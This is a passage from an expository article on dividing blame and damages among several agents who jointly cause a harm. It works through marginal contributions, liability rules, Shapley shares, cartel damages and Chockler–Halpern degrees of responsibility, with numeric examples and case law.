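# Dividing blame among several agents: shares that sum to the harm and penalties that exceed it

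## What has to be decided, and the facts it needs

Several agents often cause one harm between them, as when two firms discharge waste into the same river or two employers in turn expose the same worker to asbestos. Dividing blame among them means giving each a number, which is usually converted into money as damages, a fine or a contractual penalty. Lawyers, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to compute these numbers, and they differ on whether the numbers must add up to the harm. The best-known method that meets this requirement, and so gives additive shares, is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It averages what an agent adds to the harm over all the orders in which the agents could have joined in. Non-additive scores rate each agent separately, so their total can be more or less than the harm. The main example is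 the degree of responsibility, a score between 0 and 1 defined by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. An agent's score is lower when more other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent.

In the simplest case, three agents have caused 120 dollars of harm. Someone, such as a court, a regulator or the operator of a shared system, must decide what each agent pays and whether the payments must total 120 dollars. Charging each agent 40 dollars is the obvious answer and may well be right, but nobody can defend it without saying what the charge is for and knowing what would have happened if one or two of the agents had stayed out.

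### What the charge is for

If the purpose is to compensate the victim, the payments must add up to the loss, but they can be divided among the agents in any way. A victim who has lost 120 dollars needs 120 dollars, whoever pays it. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998) describes one legal rule that works this way, joint and several liability. Under it, a plaintiff who wins against several defendants may collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that defendant may then recover part of it from the others if the law allows.

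Compensation on its own is a weak reason for penalising anybody, because insurance also compensates victims, and far more cheaply. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. He concludes that the case for liability must rest in large part on the incentives it creates to reduce risk.

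Deterring the next harm depends instead on how much more an agent expects to pay if it acts than if it does not. This has to be calculated separately for each agent, and the results need not total 120 dollars. The right figure can exceed the harm even with a single injurer. Shavell shows that if an injurer has to pay only with probability q, because victims cannot always trace the harm to its source, damages should equal the harm divided by q. An agent that escapes liability half the time should pay 240 dollars when it is held liable for a harm of 120 dollars, which makes its expected payment 120 dollars. The aim is social efficiency, which economists define as making the sum of the harm and the cost of preventing it as small as possible. This does not require preventing all harm, because some precautions cost more than the harm they avert.

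A third purpose is to state how much each agent is to blame, whether or not money follows. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug and the patient dies of its side effects. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern point out that the doctor may be fully responsible for the death in the causal sense and yet carry no blame, if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer for the family would reply that he should have known. That dispute affects the doctor's blame but not the victim's loss, so it should change a number meant to express blame but not one meant for compensation. Chockler and Halpern caution that their measures leave out the agent's intentions and what else it could have done, both of which they think moral judgement needs. Their scores also have no unit, so turning a score of one half into dollars requires a separate decision.

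### The harm function

Dividing blame for any purpose first requires a harm function, which is a table or formula that gives the harm for each set of agents that might have acted. With three agents there are eight such sets, counting the empty one. Only one entry describes what really happened. The others are counterfactual, and most of the evidence and argument concerns them.

An agent's marginal contribution is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred without that agent's act. If h(S) is the harm when only the agents in S act, and N is the set of all agents who did act, then agent i's marginal contribution is h(N) − h(N without i). Lawyers make the same comparison when they ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct.

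All three agents in the 120-dollar case acted. That is compatible with at least three harm functions:

| Pattern | Harm if one acts | Harm if two act | Harm if all three act | Marginal contribution of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| It takes all three | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

The top row fits fires that would each have burned the house down alone. For the middle row, *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) uses an example from the 1930s in which three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough. No single push was necessary, because the car would have gone over without it, and none was sufficient alone. Each person's marginal contribution is therefore zero, even though together they pushed the car over. In the bottom row, each of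 the three was necessary for any harm to occur, so each would be charged 120 if marginal contribution set the charge.

In all three cases, an onlooker would have seen three acts and a loss of 120. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) makes the point with a forest fire. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. The equation that describes the fire depends on whether either spark was enough or the wood was so wet that it took both, and the verdict on the arsonist differs accordingly. Halpern does not think there is always a single right model. He counts it as a merit of his approach that it forces people who disagree about causes to argue about which model fits the world, since informal and legal disputes are mostly about that anyway.

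The choice can be subtle. In another of Halpern's examples, one voter controls eight votes and a second controls three. They are the only voters, and both back the winner. If each must cast all his votes for one candidate, only the first voter is a cause of the victory. If they may split their votes, the second is also a cause, because his three votes would decide the election if the first split his eight evenly. The votes actually cast are the same in both cases, and only the options that the modeller treats as possible differ.

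A table of this kind leaves out the order of events, which can affect who is to blame. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim, and one rock gets there first. A table that records only who threw puts this under "any one suffices" and treats the children alike. Most people would say the slower child did not break the bottle, but Chockler and Halpern get that answer only by adding variables for whose rock hit. When the order of events is known and matters, the model should include it.

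A marginal contribution can also be negative. Lando and Schweizer describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient and a nurse who carelessly fails to give it. The patient goes untreated and suffers a setback. If death is a loss of 10 and the setback a loss of 1, the nurse's marginal contribution is 1 − 10 = −9, because the patient would have died without her lapse. The doctor's is 1 − 1 = 0, because the patient would have gone untreated even without his error. In the examples that follow, by assumption, an extra act never reduces the harm, so no marginal contribution is negative.

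### Two polluting firms

A second example is more useful when harm is a matter of degree, as it often is. In Lando and Schweizer's version, two firms pollute, and the harm in money equals the square of their total emissions. Firm A emits 15 units and firm B emits 25. Each firm may emit up to 10 units without being negligent.

| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (due care) | B emits 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A emits 15** | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
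| **A emits 10 (due care)** | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| **A emits 0** | 625 | 100 | 0 |

The actual harm is 40 squared, or 1,600. B alone would have caused 625 and A alone 225. Compared with not emitting at all, A's marginal contribution is 1,600 − 625 = 975 and B's is 1,600 − 225 = 1,375. These add up to 2,350, which is 750 more than the harm.

Suppose A emits first and B second. A adds 225 and B then adds 1,375, which together make exactly 1,600, as the steps in any such sequence must. But marginal contribution treats every agent as if it had come last. B's figure stays the same, while A's rises from 225 to 975, because A's 15 units do far more damage on top of B's 25 than they do in clean water. The surplus of 750 (2 × 15 × 25) is harm that arises only because both firms emitted, and both firms' figures include all of it.

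Squared emissions are one example of a supermodular harm function, in which an agent's act adds at least as much harm when the others have done more. For any such function, the agents' marginal contributions sum to at least the total harm. If the agents act one after another, in any order, the harms they add sum to the total. An agent's marginal contribution is what it would add by acting last, which is at least as much as it would add in any earlier place. When an act adds less harm the more the others have done, the function is submodular and the marginal contributions sum to less than the total. Lando and Schweizer illustrate this with a river in which either of two polluters alone would kill 70 fish and both together kill 100. Each polluter's marginal contribution is 30 fish, so the contributions sum to 60. The other 40 fish would have died whichever polluter had acted alone.

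In the 120-dollar case, "it takes all three" is supermodular and "any one suffices" is submodular. The car on the cliff is neither, because the second push adds more than the first and the third adds nothing. The rule of thumb therefore does not apply, and one has to do the sum, which comes to zero.

The additive case, where each act adds the same harm whatever the others do, lies between the two. In *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation*, van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009) identify it in *Fairchild v. Glenhaven*, an English case about a man who died of mesothelioma after two employers had exposed him to asbestos. The risk of mesothelioma rises in proportion to exposure. If he had worked six years for one firm and four for the other at the same level of exposure, they would have contributed 60 and 40 per cent of the risk, and there would be no surplus or shortfall.

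That example concerns the chance of a harm of fixed size, but the same method works if the table's entries are expected harms. Van Velthoven and van Wijck discuss a case from Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson in which an accident costs 750. The probability of the accident is 0.08 if one of two actors is active and 0.20 if both are. Each actor therefore raises the probability by 0.12 when it joins the other, which is 60 per cent of the joint risk. If each pays 60 per cent of the accident's cost, they pay 900 in total, or 120 per cent. The extra 20 per cent is the share of the joint risk that the two separate risks do not account for, 0.04 out of 0.20.

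### Strict liability and negligence

The firms' figures of 975 and 1,375 use zero emissions as the baseline. The right baseline depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, as Shavell defines it, an injurer pays for the harm it causes regardless of how much care it took. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than the due care set by the court, so the victim bears any loss that occurs when everyone took due care.

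Due care for each of the two firms means emitting 10 units. According to Lando and Schweizer, legal scholars nearly agree that courts compare the actual harm with the harm under due care, rather than with the harm if the defendant had never taken part. They borrow an example about a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot wall but built a nine-foot one. A ball flies out well above ten feet and hits somebody. The owner was negligent, but he does not pay, because the proper wall would not have stopped that ball. With due care as the baseline, A's marginal contribution drops to 1,600 − 1,225 = 375 and B's to 1,600 − 625 = 975, for a total of 1,350. The harm to compare with this total is also smaller. If both firms had kept to 10 units, the harm would have been 400, so their negligence added 1,200. The total still exceeds that added harm, now by 150. In the 120-dollar case, the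 two baselines are the same if due care means not acting at all.

The rules also give agents different incentives and require courts to find out different things. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays nothing, however much harm its business still causes, and Shavell shows that it will therefore do too much business. Strict liability avoids this and also gives firms a reason to take precautions that courts can hardly police. Shavell (2024) gives the example of a construction firm that replaces an old crane because it would have to pay for any accident. With one injurer, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the right level of care and how much care the injurer took. That advantage shrinks with several injurers, because a court needs the counterfactual entries under either rule to calculate a charge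 based on marginal contribution.

The law sometimes limits the choice of rule. Shavell (2018) explains that courts in the United States may impose strict liability only if an activity is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. He thinks requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake, because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread. Someone drafting penalties into a contract, however, can choose either rule.

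Missing evidence can change what a defendant owes as much as the choice of rule does. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, a victim has to prove that a defendant's negligence caused some part of the loss, and the defendant then has to show how the loss divides. Lando and Schweizer work out what this could mean for firm A. If the court can establish what the harm would have been with A emitting 10 units, A is the cause of 375. If it can establish only what would have happened without A, the figure may be 975. If it can establish neither, A may have to answer for all 1,600. They admit that the text of the *Restatement* leaves some doubt about which fallback applies, but on any reading A's potential liability for the same conduct more than quadruples between the best evidence and the worst.

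The work starts with the harm function because every later number is computed from it, so an error in a counterfactual entry carries through to the charges. The next step is to give each agent a score, additive or not. The charges are set separately, since their purpose and the liability rule determine how a score is converted into money. They are then tested for whether they deter, whether they take more from an agent or group than it can fairly owe, and whether they treat like agents alike. If they fail a test, the charges have to be revised, and sometimes the model does too. Deciding where the money goes comes last, because the total isn't known until the charges are final. If A and B each pay their marginal contribution under strict liability, they pay 2,350 in total for a harm of 1,600, and somebody has to decide where the other 750 goes.

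## Computing shares that sum to the harm: the Shapley value

The two firms' marginal contributions sum to more than the harm because each is calculated as if that firm were the last to emit. The Shapley value brings the total back to 1,600 by putting every agent in every position equally often. It is computed by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the harm rises when each one joins. An agent's share is the average of its increases over all the orders. Within any one order the increases sum to the whole harm, so the averages do too.

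Two agents can be added in only two orders. If A comes first, it adds 225 to the harm and B then adds 1,375. If B comes first, it adds 625 and A then adds 975. A pays the average of 225 and 975, which is 600, and B pays the average of 625 and 1,375, which is 1,000. Each firm therefore pays for the harm it would have caused alone plus half of the 750 that arises only because both emitted.

These shares, 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, equal the firms' shares of total emissions because the harm is the square of emissions. Shapley shares don't equal emission shares in general. If the harm were the cube of emissions, A would still emit 37.5 per cent of the waste, but its Shapley share would be about 40 per cent.

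With more agents, it saves work to group the orders, since what an agent adds depends only on who is already there and not on how they got there. Agent i's share is then

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[h(S)-h(S\text{ without }i)\bigr]$$

where n is the number of agents, the sum runs over every set S that contains i, and s is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which i joins just after the other members of S and before everybody else. With three agents, it is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two sets in which i joins second, and 1/3 when i joins last.

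In the 120-dollar case there are six orders, and each agent comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two. If any one act suffices, the first agent adds the full 120. If any two suffice, the second agent adds it, and if it takes all three, the last one does. Each agent therefore pays 40 dollars in all three patterns, although its marginal contribution is 0 in the first two and 120 in the third. Any rule that gives identical agents equal shares and makes the shares sum to 120 produces the same result.

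The same thing can happen when the agents differ. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) describe a salmon pond in which 75 units of a chemical are lethal. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1's act was necessary, because the others reach only 60 without it, but it was not enough alone. The Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, or 80, 20 and 20 dollars for a harm of 120. In another of their examples, a railway bridge will collapse under a passing train if the extra load on it reaches 6 units. A leaves 6 units there, and B and C leave 3 each. A's load was enough alone but unnecessary, because B's and C's would have brought the bridge down anyway. The Shapley shares are again 80, 20 and 20 dollars. They match because reversing any order in the pond case gives an order in the bridge case in which the corresponding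 agent completes the harm. To tell whether an act was necessary, one has to look at the marginal contribution, which is 120 dollars for firm 1 and zero for A.

### What a judge accepts along with the formula

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, for every possible harm function. This theorem is the usual defence against the objection that averaging over orders is arbitrary. A judge who wants to divide the harm differently has to say which axiom to give up.

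The efficiency axiom requires the shares to sum to the harm, so the victim receives the whole loss and no more. Efficiency in this sense has nothing to do with keeping social costs low. The symmetry axiom requires two agents to pay the same if they add the same harm to every group that contains neither of them. Under the null-player axiom, an agent who never adds any harm pays nothing, however badly the agent behaved. Ferey and Dehez give the example of a man who was speeding on a distant highway while three people pushed a car off a mountain.

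Additivity, a less obvious condition, requires that if a case contains two separate harms, dividing each and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the total. Ferey and Dehez illustrate it with pollution that destroys two fish farms. Suppose each farm is worth 60 dollars, A and B could each have destroyed the first alone, and B and C could each have destroyed the second alone. If a court divides the harm farm by farm, A owes 30 dollars, B owes 60 (30 for each farm) and C owes 30. The court would get the same shares from a single harm function covering both farms, with a total of 120 dollars. Without additivity, a defendant could gain by having claims joined or split.

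Peyton Young showed in 1985 that two of these axioms, symmetry and summing to the harm, determine the Shapley value if we also require that an agent's share depend only on its own marginal contributions to the various groups. Suppose new evidence shows that B's waste alone would have done 825 of damage rather than 625, and that the joint harm was 1,800. A still adds 225 when it comes first and 975 when it comes second, so A still owes 600 and B's share rises to 1,200. Lawyers may find this requirement easier to accept than additivity, since it means that a defendant does not pay more because somebody else turns out to have done more harm alone.

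Symmetry is the axiom a court will most often want to relax. Under it, agents who add the same amount to the harm pay the same share, so if one of the three agents in the 120-dollar example acted on purpose and the others were careless, each still pays 40 dollars. Young warned that symmetry is not plausible when the parties differ in some other respect that should affect the division. The usual remedy is to give the agents weights.

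### Injuries that follow one another

Weights matter most when one person injures the victim and others then make the injury worse. Economists have worked out the legal use of the Shapley value in most detail for these cases. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, set up the mathematics, and Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, compare it with court decisions. They call such a case a sequential liability game, where "game" means only a set of agents with a harm function.

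Suppose three injurers act in turn. The first does 60 dollars of damage, the second adds 30 and the third adds another 30. Each later injury could happen only because of the earlier ones, as when a surgeon botches an operation on someone hurt in a traffic accident. Without the first injurer the harm is therefore zero, and without the second it is 60, whatever the third does. Under the Shapley value, the first injurer alone pays for the initial 60, the first and second split the next 30 equally, and all three split the last 30 equally, so they pay 85, 25 and 10 dollars respectively.

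Charging each injurer only for the damage it added in turn would give 60, 30 and 30. Ferey and Dehez think this is not necessarily fair, because without the first injurer nothing would have happened at all. Other rules from the same branch of game theory also sum to 120:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays what it added in turn | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Equal division | 40 | 40 | 40 |
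| Marginal contributions, minus equal parts of the surplus | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Nucleolus (makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible) | 82.50 | 22.50 | 15 |
| Shapley value | 85 | 25 | 10 |

The third row shows how simply scaling back an excess can go wrong. The marginal contributions of 120, 60 and 30 sum to 210, which is 90 more than the harm, so each injurer's share is reduced by 30. The last injurer then pays nothing, although 30 of the damage would not have occurred without it. If the second injurer had done no immediate damage, the last one would owe 10, so the second injurer's damage lowers what the last one pays. Under the Shapley value, what an injurer pays never depends on damage done before its own act. Ferey and Dehez prove that in sequential cases the Shapley value is the only rule that sums to the harm, has this property, and charges an injurer who did no immediate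 damage the same as the next in line.

Dehez and Ferey use the core, a concept Donald Gillies introduced in 1953, to decide which judgments are acceptable. A division of the harm is in the core if every group of injurers pays at least the harm it would have caused without the others. The payments sum to the total harm, so no group pays more than the harm its participation added. Dehez and Ferey describe core divisions as judgments to which no group can object. In the example, the first injurer must pay between 60 and 120, the second at most 60 and the third at most 30. Equal division is outside the core because it charges the third 40. For the polluters, a division is in the core if A pays between 225 and 975 and B pays the rest. A's Shapley value is the midpoint of that range.

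The core therefore allows a court many possible divisions, and the court can use weights to choose among them. A weighted Shapley value splits each later injury among the injurers who were necessary for it, in proportion to their weights rather than equally. In sequential cases, every weighted value lies in the core, and every core division corresponds to some set of weights. Ferey and Dehez argue that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends this approach in its two-step procedure. The factfinder first divides the damages by causation into indivisible parts, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part to those who caused it. The *Restatement* gives the example of a driver who hits a guardrail and a defective door latch that lets the passenger fall out. The driver alone is liable for the injuries the passenger would have suffered with the door shut. The driver and the manufacturer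 share liability for the rest according to fault.

An English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), shows the arithmetic. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the badly kept forecourt of the bank that employed her. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the trust. The Court of Appeal valued the fall at £53,945 and the amputation at £112,008, and held the bank 25 per cent and the trust 75 per cent responsible for the amputation. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006. With equal weights for the amputation, the bank would have borne £109,949.

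*Webb* is weaker evidence than it looks that courts already reason this way. With two injurers in sequence, every split of the second injury matches some pair of weights, so the case would have fitted the model whatever percentages the judges had chosen. The model would have failed only if the court had made the trust pay towards the fall, or had made the bank pay less than the damages for the fall. ANR, the French agency that funded Ferey's research, describes a plan to test the theory on a database of French appeal decisions. That test would be informative to the extent that it looked for judgments outside the core.

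### When more agents acted than the harm needed

Outside sequential cases, the core can be empty. If two fires would each have burned down a house worth 120 dollars, each fire-setter must pay at least 120 for the division to lie in the core, but the payments can't then sum to 120. The same problem arises with three agents when any one or any two of them suffice to cause the harm. If any two suffice, each pair must pay at least 120, so the three must pay at least 180 in total. The Shapley value still gives an answer in these cases, which is one reason it appeals to Ferey and Dehez. It splits the loss from the two fires equally, whereas a strict but-for test would hold neither fire-setter liable.

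Ferey and Dehez connect the result to a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of acts sufficient for the harm. When the harm either happens in full or not at all, an agent has a positive Shapley share exactly when its act passes this test. The test gives only a yes or no, and the size of the share adds a degree. They quote Michael Green on asbestos cases, where it may take, say, 100 units of exposure to cause cancer. If 21 defendants supplied 5 units each, none was a but-for cause, and each would owe 1/21 of the damages. If one defendant supplied 100 units and another supplied 5, the second would owe nothing, because its 5 units made no difference to whether any group of defendants reached 100.

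The pond example shows a tension between their two articles. Firm 1 and either small firm would have killed the salmon without the third firm, so neither small firm added to the harm the other two would have caused, and the only division in the core makes firm 1 pay everything. Ferey and Dehez say that this division could hardly be considered fair, and they prefer the Shapley value's shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. One article therefore recommends a division that some group can object to by the other article's standard. This conflict can't arise when the harm function is supermodular, as it is for sequences and for the two polluters, because the Shapley shares then always lie in the core. For redundant acts, somebody has to decide whether covering the loss matters more than never charging an agent above its marginal contribution.

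### Cartel damages

Courts face a similar division problem when firms fix prices. Under a 2014 European Union directive, a customer can recover its whole loss from any member of a cartel, and the other members must then contribute according to their "relative responsibility for the harm". The directive mentions turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possible criteria, but leaves the method to national law. *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages* (Napel and Welter, 2017) proposes using the Shapley value and computes it for a market with three producers.

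Firms 1 and 2 make close substitutes, and firm 3's product is a more distant substitute for both. Firm 1 charges 44.70 per unit when the firms compete and 82.20 under the cartel, so a customer who bought ten units from firm 1 and nothing from the others has lost about 375. Computing the harm function also requires the overcharge on firm 1's product for every smaller cartel that might have formed. Napel and Welter get these figures from their market model, assuming that any firm outside the cartel would have set its most profitable price.

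| Firms in the cartel | Overcharge per unit of product 1 |
|---|---|
| Only one, or none | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 28.20 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 37.49 |

Firm 3 adds 1.67 when it joins firm 1, 0.73 when it joins firm 2 and 9.29 when it joins both. With weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, its share comes to about 3.50 of the 37.49. The same calculation gives firm 1 17.2 and firm 2 16.8. In percentages, the Shapley shares differ a good deal from what simpler rules would give:

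| Basis of division | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 46.0 | 44.7 | 9.3 |
| Per head | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Units sold by the cartel | 14.8 | 38.3 | 47.0 |
| Cartel revenue | 18.9 | 46.0 | 35.1 |
| Cartel profit | 16.3 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| Revenue under competition | 29.7 | 39.1 | 31.2 |

Firm 3 would owe this customer about 35 under the Shapley value, 125 if the damages were split equally among the firms, and 176 if they were split by units sold. It sold the most, but its membership in the cartel had little effect on the price of product 1, which rose mainly because firms 1 and 2 stopped competing with each other. Napel and Welter also reject splitting damages by profit, because benefiting from a harm is not the same as causing it. A firm outside the cartel that innocently raised its prices might gain more than any member.

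*Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2021) shows that identical firms can owe different amounts to the same customer. Its example is a ring of cement plants around a lake. A builder on the southern shore loses more from the collusion of nearby plants than from the collusion of a plant on the northern shore, because distant cement was never much of an alternative. With linear demand and n identical firms (n ≥ 3), the firm that made the sale bears between 1/n and one half of its customer's overcharge. These differences cancel out if all customers sue, but not if only the southern builders do.

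Napel and Welter also simulated markets with four firms that differed in size, cost or closeness to one another. They assumed that every customer received compensation, which is the most favourable case for the simpler rules. Even so, no rule based on market shares came reliably close to the Shapley division. Dividing by cartel profit did badly in five of the six set-ups and best in the sixth. Because the simulations treat the Shapley division as correct and measure each rule's distance from it, they give no reason to reject market shares to someone who rejects one of the Shapley axioms.

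The Shapley shares are hard to compute in practice because nobody observes the smaller cartels. Napel and Welter cite an experienced practitioner who expects the necessary data to be unavailable in almost all real cases. They answer that a court already needs a counterfactual price to establish the customer's loss, and that rough estimates of the other counterfactual prices may be good enough. Elsewhere they found that merely classifying each smaller cartel as able or unable to sustain a significant overcharge works surprisingly well. In the three-firm example, a judge who counted the overcharge of 28.20 as significant and those of 1.67 and 0.73 as insignificant would divide the loss 50, 50 and 0. Firm 3's share would be wrong, but the division would be much closer to the Shapley shares than any of the market-based divisions in the table.

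### Baseline and order

In the cartel example, the counterfactual firm stays in the market and competes, because if it vanished, the customer would have no product 1 to buy. Ferey and Dehez likewise define an agent's absence as the absence of its wrongful act. The polluters' shares of 600 and 1,000 are based on strict liability, where the baseline is zero emissions. If the baseline is due care instead, the harm function includes only the harm beyond the lawful 400.

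| | A takes due care | A emits 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **B takes due care** | 0 | 225 |
| **B emits 25** | 825 | 1,200 |

A now pays half of 225 + 375, which is 300, and B pays half of 825 + 975, which is 900. These sum to 1,200, and the victim bears the other 400. A's payment falls, and so does its percentage, from 37.5 to 25, because B exceeded its limit by three times as much as A did. To make the polluters cover all 1,600, one could apply the new percentages to the whole harm, which gives 400 and 1,200, or split the lawful 400 equally and add the negligent part, which gives 500 and 1,100. So A can owe 300, 400, 500 or 600 for the same emissions, and each figure comes from a Shapley calculation. Whoever sets the penalty should choose the baseline and say which part of the harm the firms must cover before anyone computes a share.

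The same care is needed when a wrongdoer harms someone already in danger. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a 1932 New Hampshire case, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's exposed wires as he fell and died. The court limited the company's liability to what his prospects of life and health were worth at that moment, when the fall was already almost certain to kill or seriously injure him. The harm would have been far larger if measured against the prospects of a boy standing safely on the bridge.

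The actual order of events affects the Shapley shares only through the harm function. In a sequential case the effect is large, because removing the first injurer also removes everything that followed. But the averaging gives every order equal weight, regardless of who acted first. If A had emitted years before B, the Shapley shares would still be 600 and 1,000, whereas a rule that charged each firm for the harm it added at the time would give 225 and 1,375. A court may have reasons to prefer that rule even though it gives up symmetry, for instance if B knew what was already in the river and A could not foresee B's arrival.

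The Shapley value doesn't distinguish an agent who caused the harm from one who would have caused it a moment later. If the bottle that the two children threw rocks at was worth 120 dollars, the formula charges each child 60, although only one rock hit it. Recording whose rock hit doesn't change the shares, because the formula uses only the harm for each set of throwers. The judge has to determine who broke the bottle and remove the other child from the list of agents before dividing the harm.

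### Many agents

The number of entries in the harm function doubles with each additional agent. Leaving out the empty set, there are 7 for three agents, about a million for 20 and over a billion for 30. The structure of the case often reduces the number needed. A sequential case with n injurers needs only n figures, one for the damage each added. If 60 of 100 agents all did the same thing and the other 40 all did another, only the number of each kind matters, so the function needs 61 × 41 = 2,501 entries instead of more than 10^30. When a large loss consists of many separate losses, each involving a few agents, additivity allows each loss to be divided separately and the shares added up.

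When no such structure is available, the usual approach is to draw orders at random, add the agents one at a time in each, and average what each agent adds. The estimated shares still sum exactly to the harm, because the increases in each order do. The standard error of a share is the standard deviation of that agent's increases divided by the square root of the number of orders. In the 120-dollar case, each agent adds 120 dollars a third of the time and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation is about 57 dollars. A thousand random orders would give each share a standard error of about 1.80 dollars, and ten thousand would reduce it to about 57 cents. For 100 agents, a thousand orders require about 100,000 evaluations of the harm function. That is easy if a formula or simulation gives the harm, but infeasible if each evaluation needs an expert witness. Two identical agents will also get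 slightly different estimates by chance, so it makes sense to average the shares of agents known to be alike.

A related measure, the Banzhaf index, gives up the requirement that scores sum to the harm. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages an agent's contribution over all sets of the other agents, with every set counting equally:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\bigl[h(S\text{ with }i)-h(S)\bigr]$$

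An agent's Banzhaf score is what it would add on average if each of the others independently joined in with probability one half. For two agents it equals the Shapley value, so the polluters' scores are again 600 and 1,000. With three agents, there are four equally likely sets of others. If any one act suffices, an agent adds 120 only when nobody else has acted, so each agent scores 30 and the total is 90. If any two suffice, an agent adds 120 when exactly one other has acted, which happens in two of the four sets, so each scores 60 and the total is 180. If all three are needed, each scores 30 again.

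The totals vary because the increases sum to the harm along a complete order, and the Banzhaf index doesn't average over orders. If ten agents were all necessary for a harm of 120 dollars, each would score about 23 cents. Dividing every score by the total and multiplying by the harm would make the shares sum to the harm, but they would no longer satisfy additivity. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used power indices, such as Banzhaf's, to define degrees of causation. Ferey and Dehez built on their work but chose the Shapley value, which is more convenient for a court that has to divide a loss. Scores used only to grade how much each agent mattered don't have to sum to the harm.

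## Computing Chockler–Halpern degrees, which need not sum to one

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures how close the actual case was to one in which the agent's act would have decided the outcome. Unlike the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value, it involves no averaging. An agent whose act did decide the outcome scores 1, whatever the others score, so the scores need not add up to 1.

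### When an act counts as a cause

The degree builds on a definition of cause that Halpern worked out with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The definition uses a model made of variables and structural equations. A variable records one fact, such as whether an arsonist dropped a match (1) or didn't (0). An equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. In Halpern's forest-fire example, "fire" equals the larger of the values of "lightning" and "match" if either alone can start the fire, and the smaller if it takes both. The equations work in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Setting "match" to 0 may change "fire", but putting out the fire doesn't change whether anyone dropped a match. To find what would have happened without the match, one sets "match" to 0, leaves the other equations alone and solves again. When the only variables are the agents' acts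 and the harm, this amounts to looking up another value of the harm function.

The modeller also decides what to take for granted. A forest can't burn without oxygen, but if the modeller treats oxygen as background, it can't be a cause in the model. Halpern suggests that lawyers make a similar distinction when they separate conditions from causes.

When either spark was enough, the but-for test finds no cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test to run under a contingency, which is a supposed change to some of the other variables. The match counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if there had been no lightning. Their full test has three conditions:

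1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome occurs if the agent acts and fails to occur if it doesn't. The outcome must also still occur, given the act, when one puts any of the variables between act and outcome back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. "Dropping a match and sneezing" fails, because dropping the match is enough.

The second half of condition 2 handles the two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw passes the first half. But his rock did not actually hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the second half and isn't a cause. Suzy's throw passes both halves under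 the contingency that Billy doesn't throw.

### Counting the changes

The degree of an act that causes the outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose actual values must be changed to make the outcome depend on the act. If the act isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

Chockler and Halpern introduce the measure with an election among eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five of the other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered. Each voter therefore has degree 1/6, and the degrees sum to 11/6. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six who voted for the winner has degree 1, the other five have degree 0, and the sum is 6. Suppose an eleven-member board approves a plan that does 120 dollars of damage, and each member who voted for it pays their degree times 120 dollars. The members pay 220 dollars in total if the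 vote was unanimous and 720 if it was six to five, both more than the damage.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any case in which n agents acted and any m of them would have been enough. An agent's act decides the outcome only if exactly m − 1 others act. In fact n − 1 others did, so n − m of them would have to change. Then

$$\text{degree of each}=\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad \text{sum of the degrees}=\frac{n}{n-m+1}$$

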